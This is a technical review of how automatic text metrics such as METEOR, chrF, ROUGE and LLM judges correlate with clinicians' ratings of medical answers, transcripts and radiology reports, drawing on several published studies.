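A low correlation can also come from noisy ratings. If physicians disagree about which answers are accurate, no metric can match all of them, and even a perfect one will correlate only moderately with their ratings.

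Zhao and colleagues measured the physicians' agreement with an intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in ratings reflects real differences between answers. For a single physician it was 0.852. Averaging several raters cancels some of their individual errors, and the standard formula for the reliability of an average of three is

3r / (1 + 2r)

where r is the reliability of one rater. With r = 0.852, this gives 2.556/2.704, or about 0.945. The highest correlation a metric can be expected to reach is the square root of that, about 0.97.

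Noise in the physicians' ratings therefore explains almost none of METEOR's low correlation. Dividing the correlation of 0.240 by the ceiling of 0.97 corrects for this noise and raises it only to 0.247. The researchers calculated reliability on all 175 answers, and it may be a little lower for the 150 that they scored automatically. But even if a single physician's reliability were 0.75, the ceiling would still be 0.95. For noise to reduce a true correlation of 0.8 to 0.24, the averaged ratings would need a reliability of only 0.09. The GPT-4 judge reached a correlation of 0.758 with the same ratings, which would be impossible if they were mostly noise.

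That calculation is for specialists judging accuracy, and physicians agree more on some things than on others. *CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) collected three answers to each of 100 questions that patients had asked on a health app: one from physicians, one from GPT-4 and one from Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model. Three physicians rated each answer for correctness, relevance and whether it communicated risks. They rated some answers as a whole and others sentence by sentence.

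The researchers measured agreement with Randolph's kappa, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by picking categories at random.

| Quality | Whole answer | Sentence by sentence, two ways of scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 and 0.88 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 and 0.29 |
| Communicates risks | 0.24 | 0.43 and 0.27 |

Agreement on risks was low either way. Bologna and colleagues suggest that raters disagree because they must consider what an answer should have included as well as what it did. A metric that correlates poorly with these ratings may still match them as well as another physician would.

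Agreement on correctness was high partly because nearly all the answers were correct. Three physicians who each marked a random 90% of answers as correct and split the rest between the other two categories would get a kappa of about 0.72. The reliability in the rare-disease study is better evidence that physicians can agree on accuracy, because the answers there varied much more in quality.

Physicians may also under-credit short answers. In *CQA-EVAL*, physician-written answers averaged 106 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 124 for GPT-4 and 170 for Llama. The physicians' answers scored 0.78 out of 1 for correctness when raters judged the whole answer, but 0.99 when they judged single sentences. GPT-4's answers rose only from 0.92 to 0.98. Bologna and colleagues think raters take length as a sign of information. METEOR and chrF also penalize brevity, so part of their agreement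 with ratings of whole answers could come from a shared bias. This effect was probably small in the rare-disease study, because the physicians' ratings had a correlation of only 0.167 with length.

### METEOR and chrF++ against clinicians' rankings

METEOR did considerably better in a study that used clinician-written references and also tested chrF++. For *MedAlign*, Fleming, Lozano and colleagues (2023) asked clinicians what they would want an AI assistant to do with a patient's record, such as summarizing the last annual check-up. For 303 of these instructions, a clinician read the matching record and wrote a brief reference response. Six systems responded to the same instructions: GPT-4 in three setups, and three small open models that could read only a short part of each record. Clinicians ranked the six responses to each instruction without knowing which system had produced each one.

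The researchers compared each metric's ranking of the responses with the clinicians' ranking and averaged the results.

| Compared with clinicians' rankings | Mean Kendall's tau | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| COMET | 0.37 | 0.33 to 0.41 |
| BERTScore | 0.34 | 0.30 to 0.38 |
| METEOR | 0.32 | 0.28 to 0.36 |
| chrF++ | 0.29 | 0.25 to 0.33 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.27 | 0.23 to 0.31 |
| Another clinician | 0.44 | 0.34 to 0.53 |

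COMET is a neural translation metric trained on human ratings, and here it also used excerpts from the patient's record. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.32 means METEOR agreed with a clinician on 66% of pairs, compared with about 64% for chrF++ and 72% for a second clinician.

Noise matters more in this study than in the one on rare diseases, because the clinicians agreed with each other only moderately, at 0.44. A perfect metric could still score higher than that, because its comparison with a clinician would contain one person's errors instead of two people's. Under the same normal approximation as before, the ceiling would be about 0.59, and METEOR and chrF++ reached about half of it.

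The task probably suited overlap metrics, because 223 of the 303 instructions asked for information to be found in the record and summarized. A correct response and the reference would both often repeat the record's drug names, dates and test results. The clinicians also ranked responses to the same instruction, whereas the rare-disease study pooled answers to different questions, whose scores can differ just because one reference is easier to match than another.

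Large differences between the systems also helped. Clinicians judged 52% to 65% of the GPT-4 responses correct, but only 32% to 35% of those from the small models. Six responses form 15 pairs, nine of which compare GPT-4 with a small model. The paper's win rates imply that clinicians preferred the GPT-4 response in 74% of such pairs, excluding ties. Someone who always put GPT-4 first in those nine pairs and guessed in the other six would agree with the clinicians on about 64% of all pairs, for a tau of 0.29.

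That matches chrF++ and is only slightly below METEOR, without reading any of the responses. It does not prove that the metrics worked this way, since GPT-4's responses also contained more correct facts that could match the reference. But a tau of about 0.3 in this study is weak evidence that either metric can tell a correct response from an incorrect one when both come from equally capable systems.

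*MedAlign* tested only chrF++, but *Revisiting Automatic Question Summarization Evaluation in the Biomedical Domain* (2023) includes plain chrF and compares metrics with human ratings of shortened medical questions. On whether the summary was consistent with the original question, chrF correlated better with the ratings than any other metric, including several based on language models, but the correlation was only 0.25. The paper concludes that n-gram metrics suit this task better because the summaries are short.

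Moramarco, Papadopoulos Korfiatis and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation*, had five clinicians listen to 57 mock consultations, correct computer-generated notes and list the errors. Levenshtein distance, one of the simplest of the 18 metrics tested, did as well as BERTScore or better. It counts the single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other. Like chrF, it compares characters, but it is much more sensitive to order. It roughly measures how much typing a correction takes, which may be why it did well in a study where clinicians edited notes.

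These results give no reason to think that comparing characters is worse than comparing words, but none of the three studies used chrF on answers to patients' questions. The reasons to doubt chrF for such answers are its letter matching, which gives "hypotension" more credit than "high blood pressure" when the reference term is "hypertension", and its modest agreement with clinicians and other raters on the related tasks in these studies.

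### Answers with several references

MORQA, the benchmark by Yim and colleagues that includes the wound-care test, shows more broadly how well overlap metrics do with several references. It has 16,041 expert judgements of answers in English and Chinese, and its skin and wound questions have at least two references each. It has no results for METEOR or chrF, but it does for BLEU and ROUGE, which also depend on the reference's wording.

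The English and Chinese questions both cover skin conditions and wounds. The English set also covers general consumer health, while the Chinese set includes online conversations with doctors. The table gives Spearman's rho between each metric's scores and the experts' ratings. BLEU here is a variant designed for several reference answers, and BERTScore is the highest score against any one of them.

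| | Skin, English | Wounds, English | Consumer health, English | Skin, Chinese | Wounds, Chinese | Conversations, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.12 | -0.01 | 0.17 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| BLEU | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| BERTScore | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
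| Gemini 1.5 Pro as judge | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

In English, the overlap metrics never exceed 0.30, and the two judges stay between 0.37 and 0.46. The judges' lead is smaller than in the rare-disease study, and BERTScore matches or beats them on consumer health. The judges are clearly ahead of every other method in both languages only on wounds.

ROUGE-2 did surprisingly well in Chinese, slightly better than both judges on skin questions and about as well on conversations. Yim and colleagues attribute the simpler metrics' strong results in Chinese to shorter sentences. The rating task probably contributed too. The English-language doctors judged overall quality and could disagree with the references, but the Chinese expert judged whether an answer was factually consistent with them. That is closer to what an overlap metric measures, so a high correlation there does not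 mean that the metric reflects the quality of medical advice.

The choice of statistic also affects how large the judges' lead appears. Yim and colleagues also counted how often each method agreed with the experts on whether one system's answer won, lost or tied against another's. On consumer health, GPT-4o agreed with the experts 65% of the time and BERTScore only 29%, although BERTScore had the higher rho. Yim and colleagues counted two scores as tied if they differed by less than 0.05. BERTScore's values usually lie close together, so this rule probably turned many of its correct preferences into ties.

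The judges' correlations are far below the 0.758 that GPT-4 reached on rare diseases. One likely reason is that the doctors rated answers about skin and wounds on a three-value scale (0, 0.5 and 1), which leaves many answers tied. Some sets also had only one rater, so that rater's errors did not average out.

### Diagnoses, research questions and written reasoning

Two studies from 2024 had already found weak agreement between overlap metrics and experts, but their judges and medical metrics were not always better.

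In *Development of a Human Evaluation Framework and Correlation with Automated Metrics*, Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 suggest diagnoses from 186 hospital progress notes. Physicians and other medical professionals rated how plausible and specific the diagnoses were and whether any were missing. ROUGE-L, the only overlap metric tested, had a Spearman correlation of 0.113 with these ratings. Its Pearson correlation was similar, with a confidence interval that included zero.

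Medical vocabulary helped very little. The best metric, SapBERT Score, compares words using a language model trained on the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), and had a correlation of only 0.185. Another metric replaced words with UMLS concept codes and computed an F-score on the codes. This should give full credit for "heart attack" against "myocardial infarction", but its correlation was 0.060, lower than ROUGE-L's. None of the ten metrics was significantly better than ROUGE-L.

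Here the answers and references probably often differed in content, which synonym matching cannot resolve. GPT-3.5 listed its top three diagnoses, while the reference was the doctor's own list of the patient's problems.

Hijazi, Mollá and colleagues (2024), in *Using Large Language Models to Evaluate Biomedical Query-Focused Summarisation*, studied answers from BioASQ, a yearly competition in answering questions from the biomedical literature. Human judges had rated each answer for precision and recall, meaning how much of its information was in the known answer and how much of the known answer's information it contained. They had also rated readability and repetition. For precision and recall combined, the correlations were:

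| Method | Spearman's rho |
|---|---|
| ROUGE-2 | 0.364 |
| GPT-3.5, simple prompt | 0.388 |
| SciBERTScore, a BERTScore for scientific text | 0.391 |
| GPT-4, also given other scores | 0.501 |
| GPT-3.5, trained on earlier human ratings | 0.511 |

An LLM judge may be no better than an overlap metric. An off-the-shelf GPT-3.5 judge did about as well as ROUGE overall, but its precision was lower (0.370 against 0.412). Asking it to explain its reasoning or showing it six examples did not help. Training it on human ratings did improve results, as did giving GPT-4 the trained model's scores along with measures of repetition and readability.

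The BioASQ result also shows a limit of overlap metrics, because ROUGE correlated only moderately with judges' ratings of shared information, which it is supposed to approximate. All the answers came from the researchers' own systems, which were average to good, so the narrow range of quality may have lowered every correlation.

*Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* (Zhou, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested METEOR on written reasoning. Medical experts wrote step-by-step explanations for 500 difficult questions, and other experts rated twelve models' explanations. METEOR, BLEU, ROUGE-L, BERTScore and BLEURT (another metric trained on human ratings) had Pearson correlations of -0.17 to 0.45 with those ratings, depending on the metric and model. A GPT-4o-mini judge given the expert-written explanation reached 0.68 to 0.87. Without that explanation, the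 same judge reached 0.01 to 0.27, no better than the overlap metrics.

The judge evidently needed the experts' explanations, but METEOR and the other metrics could not use them in the same way. A chain of reasoning can be worded in even more ways than an answer, so these figures may be lower than METEOR's would be on final answers.

*Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, the 2026 journal version of the HIV benchmark, reports that the GPT-4o judge agreed with four clinicians' assessments better than word overlap did. The clinicians rated only nine answers, which the researchers had chosen to cover a wide range of quality, so the comparison supports the direction of the other results but provides little evidence about the size of the difference.

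### When correct answers share the reference's wording

METEOR can give high scores to correct medical answers when there is essentially one way to phrase them. In *EchoQA*, Moukheiber, Moukheiber and colleagues (2025) built 771,244 question-answer pairs from heart ultrasound reports. The questions are about specific findings, such as whether a scan is adequate to assess the left ventricle, and each reference answer is a sentence from the report.

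After training on part of this collection, Mistral-7B, a small open model, had an average METEOR score of 0.965. Clinicians reviewed 1,500 of its answers and judged 1,485 correct, or 99%. This close agreement does not show that METEOR can handle paraphrase. The model had learned to answer with the reports' own sentences, so its correct answers were likely to be worded much like the references.

They also don't show that METEOR can identify the 15 wrong answers. In one kind of error, the model called the wall of the left ventricle normal when the note described a mild abnormality. Such an answer could differ from the reference by only a word or two and would then lose little of its score. The paper gives no correlation between METEOR and the clinicians' verdicts on single answers.

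Other models in the study scored much lower. GPT-4o averaged 0.64 without examples and 0.82 after seeing three. The examples may have helped it find the right information, but they also showed it how the answers should be worded. Clinicians reviewed answers only from the trained Mistral model, so it is unclear how many of GPT-4o's low-scoring answers were wrong and how many were correct but worded differently.

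*Semantic Answer Similarity for Evaluating Question Answering Models* (2021) compared metrics with human judgements of whether two answers to a general, non-medical question mean the same thing. METEOR's scores correlated moderately well with the judgements when the answers shared some words, but very weakly when they shared none, even though METEOR can match stems and synonyms. A metric has to recognize paraphrases when answers share no words, so a test set with few such answers will make METEOR look more reliable than it is.

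## Ranking systems instead of answers

Developers often want to know which of several systems is best, not whether one answer is right. They average each system's metric scores over a whole test set and compare the averages. To check a metric used this way, researchers measure system-level agreement, which is the correlation between the systems' ranking by average metric score and their ranking by experts' average rating.

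A metric's correlation with human judges can be high across whole systems even if the metric is poor on single texts. In METEOR's 2005 validation, the correlation was far higher for systems (0.964) than for sentences. *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019) reports a similar gap for BLEU on translation into English, with correlations above 0.9 for systems and below 0.5 for single segments.

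### What averaging removes

Part of any answer's score is luck, such as whether a correct answer uses the expert's word "kidneys" or says "renal" instead. Over many questions, these differences largely cancel out. If the random part of a score has a standard deviation of s, the random part of an average over n answers has a standard deviation of s/√n, so averaging over 100 answers cuts it to a tenth.

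As with single answers, a penalty that lowers every system's score equally doesn't change their ranking. One oddly worded expert reference therefore does little harm, because every system loses points on that question.

Suppose the references are 40 words long and two systems write 15-word answers. A correct answer matches 10 reference words and a wrong one matches 8. Without the chunk penalty, the METEOR score is 100/(15 + 360), or 0.27, for a correct answer and 0.21 for a wrong one. Suppose also that chance differences in wording give the scores a standard deviation of 0.07, about the spread of METEOR scores within one model in the rare-disease study by Zhao and colleagues.

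Suppose a correct answer from one system outscores a wrong answer from the other only about 70% of the time. If the first system is right on 80 of 100 questions and the second on 50, their average scores still rank them correctly about 95% of the time, even though both systems lose roughly three quarters of the available credit.

### A penalty that does not cancel

Now suppose the second system also answers 80 questions correctly, but writes 40-word answers that closely follow the reference's wording. Its wrong answers differ from its correct ones by two words, as before.

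| | Terse system | System close to the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Length of answer | 15 words | 40 words |
| Matching words, correct answer | 10 | 28 |
| Matching words, wrong answer | 8 | 26 |
| METEOR, correct answer | 0.27 | 0.70 |
| METEOR, wrong answer | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| Average, 80 of 100 correct | 0.26 | 0.69 |

The two systems are equally accurate, but one scores more than twice as high. Even if the second system got all 100 questions wrong, its average would be 0.65, far above the 0.27 that the terse system would get if it answered them all correctly. A larger test set would not help, because it would shrink the random error around a misleading difference and make the result look more certain.

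Within each system, METEOR still scores correct answers above wrong ones. The problem arises only when comparing systems, because the same score corresponds to a different level of quality in each. *A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics* (von Däniken, Deriu and Cieliebak, 2024) formally states that comparing systems by their average metric scores is fair only if outputs with the same metric score receive the same average human rating in every system. If people rate one system's outputs C points higher than another's at every metric score, the two systems differ by C in quality when their metric scores are identical.

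Among 15 systems that translated Chinese into English in 2023, they found that a score of 0.7 on XCOMET, a neural metric, corresponded to a human rating of -5.2 for the best system and -10.2 for the worst, where 0 is a perfect translation. As a result, the worst system rose from 15th place to 12th.

Von Däniken and colleagues then measured the gap, in human rating points, between the system that each metric overrates most and the one it underrates most. The gap was 4.29 for chrF and 4.53 for a dummy metric that gives each system a fixed score based on its name, plus random noise. This measure captures both unequal treatment of systems and weak agreement with human ratings on single sentences. A metric with no information about quality would get about 4.47, the difference between the best and worst systems' average human ratings. chrF's figure may therefore owe as much to its weak agreement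 on single sentences as to unequal treatment of systems.

Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, separate lasting bias from random error more directly. They took 1,324 pairs of systems that translate into English and checked whether each metric and the human ratings ranked the same system higher. They resampled the data to estimate how much of the disagreement would remain with unlimited texts and ratings.

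| | chrF, translations | METEOR, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with a different winner | 12.4% | 29.6% |
| Due to the metric's bias | 10.5 points | 28.7 points |
| Due to the limited test set | 0.9 points | 0.5 points |
| Due to noise in human ratings | 1.0 points | 0.4 points |

Almost all of the error was bias, so longer test sets would hardly have improved either metric. METEOR's figure comes from only 136 pairs of systems, but it may be more relevant to medical answers, because people who summarize a text, like people who answer medical questions, choose what to include.

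Wei and Jia also point out that human ratings are unbiased on average but vary a lot, so a small human evaluation can easily favor the worse system. In translation, some metrics were better than a small number of human judgements at identifying the better system, particularly when the two were close in quality.

### Twenty-eight systems and 100 patient cases

The strongest evidence for scoring medical answers against references comes from the ArchEHR-QA study by Soni and Demner-Fushman, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in May 2026. The study covered 28 systems, of which 24 were entries in a 2025 competition and four were baselines. Each system answered the same 100 patient cases, for a total of 2,800 answers.

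Three medical students rated every answer on three dimensions:

- Does it answer the question? "Yes" counts 2, "partially" 1 and "no" 0.
- Does it use the evidence in the note? The answer gets 1 if the note supports at least one statement, 0 if it uses none of the evidence, and -1 if the note contradicts a statement.
- Does it use general medical knowledge? Appropriate knowledge counts 1, none 0, and incorrect or contradictory knowledge -1.

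The students often disagreed. Fleiss' kappa, another measure of agreement that allows for chance, was 0.347 for answering the question, 0.222 for evidence and 0.159 for knowledge.

Averaging helped the human ratings too. Soni and Demner-Fushman ranked the systems by adding up all the ratings, and again with a statistical model that estimates each rater's reliability. With only one of the three ratings per answer, the model produced nearly the same order for the first dimension (Kendall's tau of 0.96). This figure is a little high because the two rankings share some ratings, but noise in single ratings evidently changed the ranking little.

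The researchers tested BLEU, ROUGE, BERTScore, SARI, AlignScore and MEDCON, but reported no results for METEOR or chrF. SARI comes from text simplification, AlignScore uses a language model to check whether one text supports another, and MEDCON compares medical concepts. The researchers scored each answer against the clinician's answer, and separately against a substitute reference made of the patient's question and the essential sentences from the note.

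For whether the answers addressed the question, agreement with the ranking from the summed ratings was as follows:

| Metric | Reference | Kendall's tau | Pairs of systems in the same order, ignoring ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | Clinician's answer | 0.56 | 78% |
| ROUGE-1 | Clinician's answer | 0.44 | 72% |
| AlignScore | Clinician's answer | 0.39 | 70% |
| BLEU | Note sentences | -0.39 | 30% |
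| SARI | Note sentences | -0.40 | 30% |

With 28 systems, chance would give a tau above 0.26 or below -0.26 only about 5% of the time, so none of these results is likely to be due to chance, though the small gap between BERTScore and ROUGE-1 could be. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words, which makes it the metric in the study most similar to METEOR. METEOR would probably have ranked these systems moderately well too, but its heavier weight on recall could have made its tau higher or lower. The study includes no metric closely similar to chrF.

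The negative values probably come from systems that copied the note. According to Soni and Demner-Fushman, answers got low ratings on this dimension mainly because they rephrased the evidence without addressing the patient's question. Such an answer matches the note well but the clinician's answer badly. One system, M23 in their supplement, scored highest of the 28 on five of the six metrics when the reference was the note, including 18.6 out of 100 on BLEU. Against the clinicians' answers, it came last on all six, with a BLEU score of 0.6.

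The pattern reversed for the use of evidence. SARI against the note had a tau of 0.55 to 0.66, depending on how the researchers combined the ratings, and BLEU had 0.31 to 0.44. One supported statement was enough for a "yes", so a system could do well by copying from the note. A developer who has the notes but no clinician-written answers could use BLEU to find systems that stick to the record, but would choose the wrong systems for answering patients if they relied on the same scores.

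The conditions were also unusually favourable for comparing averages. Systems and clinicians had the same 75-word limit, so there was little room for the differences in length that distort the example above. Chatbots with no word limit would be harder to rank this way, because some answer in two sentences and others in two pages.

A good overall tau is also weak evidence that a metric can rank systems of similar quality, because it includes many easy comparisons between good and bad systems. Nine of the 28 systems had BERTScores between 40.2 and 42.5 out of 100. In the MedAlign study, Fleming and colleagues found that COMET, their best metric, ranked the GPT-4 setups above the small open models, as clinicians did. But it did not reliably reproduce the clinicians' preferences among the three GPT-4 setups, or between two sizes of the open model Vicuna. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations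 of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022) likewise warns that the score improvements researchers commonly report may not reliably predict human judgement.

Averaging several metrics does not necessarily balance their faults, because the metrics with the widest range of scores have the most influence on the ranking. *HealthNLP_Retrievers at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026) explains that this year's competition ranks written answers by the plain average of the same six kinds of metric. Across the 28 earlier systems, scores against the clinicians' answers spanned about 39 points on AlignScore but only about 8 on BLEU, so BLEU would barely affect the order.

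Soni and Demner-Fushman recommend using metrics to compare systems quickly and to detect when an update makes one worse. They do not propose replacing human evaluation where safety is at stake, and they recommend that experts review ambiguous or high-risk answers. Clinicians would still have to write the references. They also point out that their raters were students without independent clinical experience, that nobody resolved the raters' disagreements, and that the metrics matched individual ratings less well than the ranking of systems.

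### Six models on rare diseases

METEOR did much worse at ranking the models in the rare-disease study, where its correlation with physicians on single answers was already weak. The table gives each model's average over 25 answers, with GPT-4's answers as the references.

| Model | Physicians (1 to 5) | METEOR | ROUGE-L | GPT-4 as judge (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 3.53 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 3.68 |
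| Mistral | 3.43 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 3.28 |
| Qwen 2 | 3.40 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 3.08 |
| Gemma 2 | 2.95 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 3.12 |
| Llama 3.2 | 2.93 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 2.60 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 2.64 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 2.52 |

Based on these averages, Kendall's tau with the physicians' ranking is 0.20 for METEOR, about 0.53 for ROUGE-L and 0.87 for the GPT-4 judge. The GPT-4o judge ranked all six models in the same order as the physicians, and the lowest tau among the six judges was 0.60.

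Zhao and colleagues write that several overlap metrics gave relatively high scores to DeepSeek-R1-8B, the model the physicians rated lowest. Their figures support this only weakly, because the model came fourth of six on METEOR and fifth on ROUGE-L, BLEU and BERTScore. It did beat Mistral on METEOR, although the physicians rated Mistral 0.79 points higher.

Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2 are a clearer case. The physicians rated them almost equally accurate, at 2.95 and 2.93, but Llama's METEOR score was more than twice as high. That METEOR gap of 0.15 over 25 answers is far too large to be chance, given how much the scores varied within each model. The terse system in the earlier example shows the same pattern. Gemma 2 also came last on the other three similarity metrics. This would fit its answers being shorter than GPT-4's, but a different choice of content could have had the same effect.

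Six models are too few for a precise tau. Three of METEOR's six reversed pairs also involve models whose average physician ratings were within 0.13 points of each other, so those reversals mean little. *Human vs Automatic Metrics*, a 2018 study, had a similar problem with few systems. It found only one significant system-level correlation between a metric and human ratings, which was between METEOR and ratings of whether a text had the right meaning. METEOR can therefore rank systems well in some settings, and the rare-disease result is more useful as a warning about differences in style than as an estimate of how often METEOR fails.

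### Training a model on the references' style

Developers also use these scores to decide whether further training has improved a model. This is risky when the training texts and the references come from the same source, because the model can learn their style without learning any medicine.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *When Metrics Disagree*, trained Llama-2-7B, a small open model from Meta, on 5,000 conversations between patients and doctors that ChatGPT had generated using a database of diseases. They used the similarity metrics to compare the trained model with the original on 84 dialogues, and had GPT-4 rate both models' answers to 20 questions.

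| | Original model | Trained model | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| METEOR | 0.100 | 0.123 | 0.045 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.182 | 0.221 | 0.007 |
| BLEU | 0.003 | 0.022 | 0.004 |
| GPT-4, accuracy (1 to 5) | 2.80 | 2.65 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4, helpfulness (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 3.15 | 0.76 |

METEOR rose by 22% and BLEU more than sixfold, while GPT-4 rated the trained model slightly lower on accuracy, helpfulness, relevance and comprehensiveness. Sun and colleagues call this a profound disagreement, but none of the differences in GPT-4's ratings is statistically significant. With only 20 questions, the ratings are compatible with a small decline, no change or a modest improvement.

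The similarity scores most likely rose because the model had learned to phrase its answers as ChatGPT does. BLEU and ROUGE-2, which depend most on phrasing, had the largest relative gains. No clinician rated the answers, so it is unknown whether the training made the medical advice better or worse.

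## Evidence from radiology, speech transcripts and drug labels

When METEOR scores agree poorly with physicians' judgments, the metric may be penalizing new wording too much, dangerous errors too little, or both. Most studies of medical answers cannot distinguish between these faults. Researchers working with speech transcripts and radiology reports have tested for them more directly, but their findings apply only partly to medical answers because the texts differ.

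### Errors in transcribed conversations

*WER is Unaware* (Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues, 2025) examines whether word error rate (WER) or any other metric reflects how much clinical harm a mistake could do when software transcribes patients' speech. WER, the usual measure for such software, is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the length of the correct transcript.

The study took 298 patient utterances that the software had transcribed imperfectly from 42 conversations, half of them real follow-up calls after cataract surgery and half mock consultations in general practice. Two ophthalmologists compared each faulty transcript with what the patient had said. They scored it 0 if the error did not change their understanding of the patient's condition, 1 if it did but with minimal clinical impact, and 2 if the impact was significant. They agreed on 79% of the utterances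 and settled the rest by discussion.

The researchers removed 20 utterances that differed only in fillers such as "um" and scored the other 278 against the correct transcripts. In the table, a higher tau means that more serious errors tended to get worse scores. The last column compares errors labelled 2 with errors labelled 0, on a scale of 0 to 1.

| Metric | Kendall's tau with clinical impact | How much lower serious errors scored than harmless ones |
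|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| chrF++ | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| METEOR | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| BERTScore | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| WER | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Small language-inference model | 0.42 | 0.51 |

The language-inference model, which estimates whether each of two sentences follows from the other, had the highest tau of the 28 metrics. Ellis and colleagues call the overlap metrics the weakest family, which is true of BLEU, but METEOR and chrF both did slightly better than WER and its four close relatives. chrF may have benefited from the kind of errors speech software makes, since a harmless error often leaves most of a word's letters in place.

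All these values look lower than they would with a finer rating scale, because most of the errors were harmless and so shared a label, and tied labels limit how high tau can go. If 60% of the utterances were labeled 0 and 20% had each of the other two labels, even a perfect metric would reach only about 0.75 in the usual version of tau.

Two utterances show how the metrics go wrong. In the first, a doctor asks a patient who is short of breath about swollen lips and a closing throat. The patient begins "Not throat" and then describes a feeling in the lips, but the software transcribes the first words as "not so". The clinicians gave this error a label of 2, because a closing throat can signal a life-threatening allergic reaction and the transcript no longer rules it out. In the second, a patient who denies nausea says "been feeling fine actually", which the software transcribes as "it's sitting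 fine actually", and the clinicians labelled this error 0.

| | Throat error (serious) | "Sitting fine" (harmless) |
|---|---|---|
| METEOR | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| chrF | 0.84 | 0.58 |

METEOR's scores follow from the 2005 formula. In the first utterance, 16 of the reference's 17 words match. The second has six words, and four match in two chunks, so its score is 0.667 × 0.9375, or 0.625. The dangerous error, in the first utterance, scores higher because the patient said more around it. All 28 metrics ranked these two transcripts in the wrong order. An LLM judge that the researchers had tuned on part of the labelled data gave each transcript the same label as the clinicians did.

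This study tests whether METEOR and chrF scores separate serious errors from trivial ones in transcripts, where nobody has deliberately reworded anything, and it found that they do so only weakly. It cannot measure how much the metrics under-credit a correct paraphrase, because a transcript has only one right wording. In medical answers, legitimate rewording creates additional mismatches, which should make serious errors harder to pick out.

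In another respect, the transcripts were the harder test, because every one contained an error and the metrics had to rank errors by severity. In MedAlign, where METEOR reached a tau of 0.32, the responses ranged from correct to plainly inadequate. The values from the two studies are therefore not directly comparable.

### Radiology reports in another style

Radiology reports are more like medical answers because two radiologists can describe the same scan correctly in different words. Developers of report-writing systems usually score the output against the radiologist's report.

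*CTest-Metric* (Sharma, Bejar and colleagues, 2026) tested eight metrics on chest CT reports. Seven systems wrote the reports, and a language model then rephrased them with instructions to keep the clinical content. Scores on the text metrics (BLEU, ROUGE, METEOR and BERTScore) fell by 1% to 49%, depending on the metric and the system. The researchers did not separately check that the rephrased reports kept their meaning, so some of the drop may reflect changes in meaning.

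In *Automatic Evaluation of Healthcare LLMs Beyond Question-Answering*, rephrasing barely changed BLEU and ROUGE scores, which were already low. The CT systems, by contrast, had trained on reports from the same collection as the references, so their output probably started out closer to the references in style, which left more room for their scores to fall.

An earlier study, *ReXamine-Global* (Banerjee, Saenz and colleagues, 2024), separates the effect of style from the effect of errors. (The first author is Oishi Banerjee, not the Banerjee who co-designed METEOR.) The researchers collected 240 chest X-ray reports from hospitals in six countries. GPT-4 rewrote each report in a standard style, then added a few errors to the rewritten version to create the candidate. The researchers scored each candidate against both the radiologist's original and the restyled report without the errors. Both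 references should have the same content, so a metric unaffected by style would give similar scores. A clinician checked ten of the restyled reports and found no meaningful change in content.

BLEU-2, which counts single words and word pairs, averaged between 0.69 and 0.74 against the restyled references, depending on the hospital. Against the originals, the same candidates averaged between 0.13 and 0.25. Two physicians found about two to four GPT-4 errors per report. An identical copy would score 1, so these errors lowered the score by roughly 0.3, and the change of style lowered it by another 0.44 to 0.57.

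A metric in which GPT-4 counts the lines needing correction gave similar results with either reference. At the Australian hospital, for example, GPT-4 counted an average of 4.2 faulty lines when the original reports were the reference and 3.9 when the restyled reports were.

Banerjee and colleagues did not test METEOR or chrF. METEOR would probably lose less than BLEU-2, because it accepts some synonyms and does not require matching word pairs. But both metrics would probably show the same kind of effect in clinical question answering, since expert answers also vary in style. Replacing one physician's reference answers with another's could change scores considerably even if the system stayed the same.

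### Errors that the scores barely register

Sharma and colleagues also had a language model insert errors into the reference reports, mostly by swapping left and right or by adding or removing a negation. The rest of the wording stayed the same. Even with several errors, BERTScore fell by only 0.02, the smallest drop of any metric. GREEN, which scores a report by the number of errors a language model finds in it, fell by 0.08 for one error, 0.13 for two and 0.61 for several. No metric fell much for a single error, although confusing left and right once can be enough to harm a patient.

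The X-ray study has an example of each fault. One candidate report placed a catheter in the left jugular vein instead of the right, put a chest drain on the wrong side and added a collapsed lung that the radiologist had ruled out. The reviewers counted six errors, but its BLEU-2 score of 0.42 was well above the hospital's average of 0.23. Another candidate had only one error and scored 0.09. The reference was a single sentence about probable bronchitis, and the candidate gave much the same finding at greater length and stated that nothing else was wrong. Doctors also differ in how much they spell out when they answer patients.

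### Agreement with radiology experts

In their third test, Sharma and colleagues compared the metrics with clinical experts' ratings of 175 reports. Spearman's rho was 0.70 for GREEN and between 0.26 and 0.35 for the group of text metrics that includes METEOR. By the same conversion as for the rare-disease answers, GREEN ranks about 75% of pairs of reports in the same order as the experts, and the text metrics rank 59% to 62% in that order.

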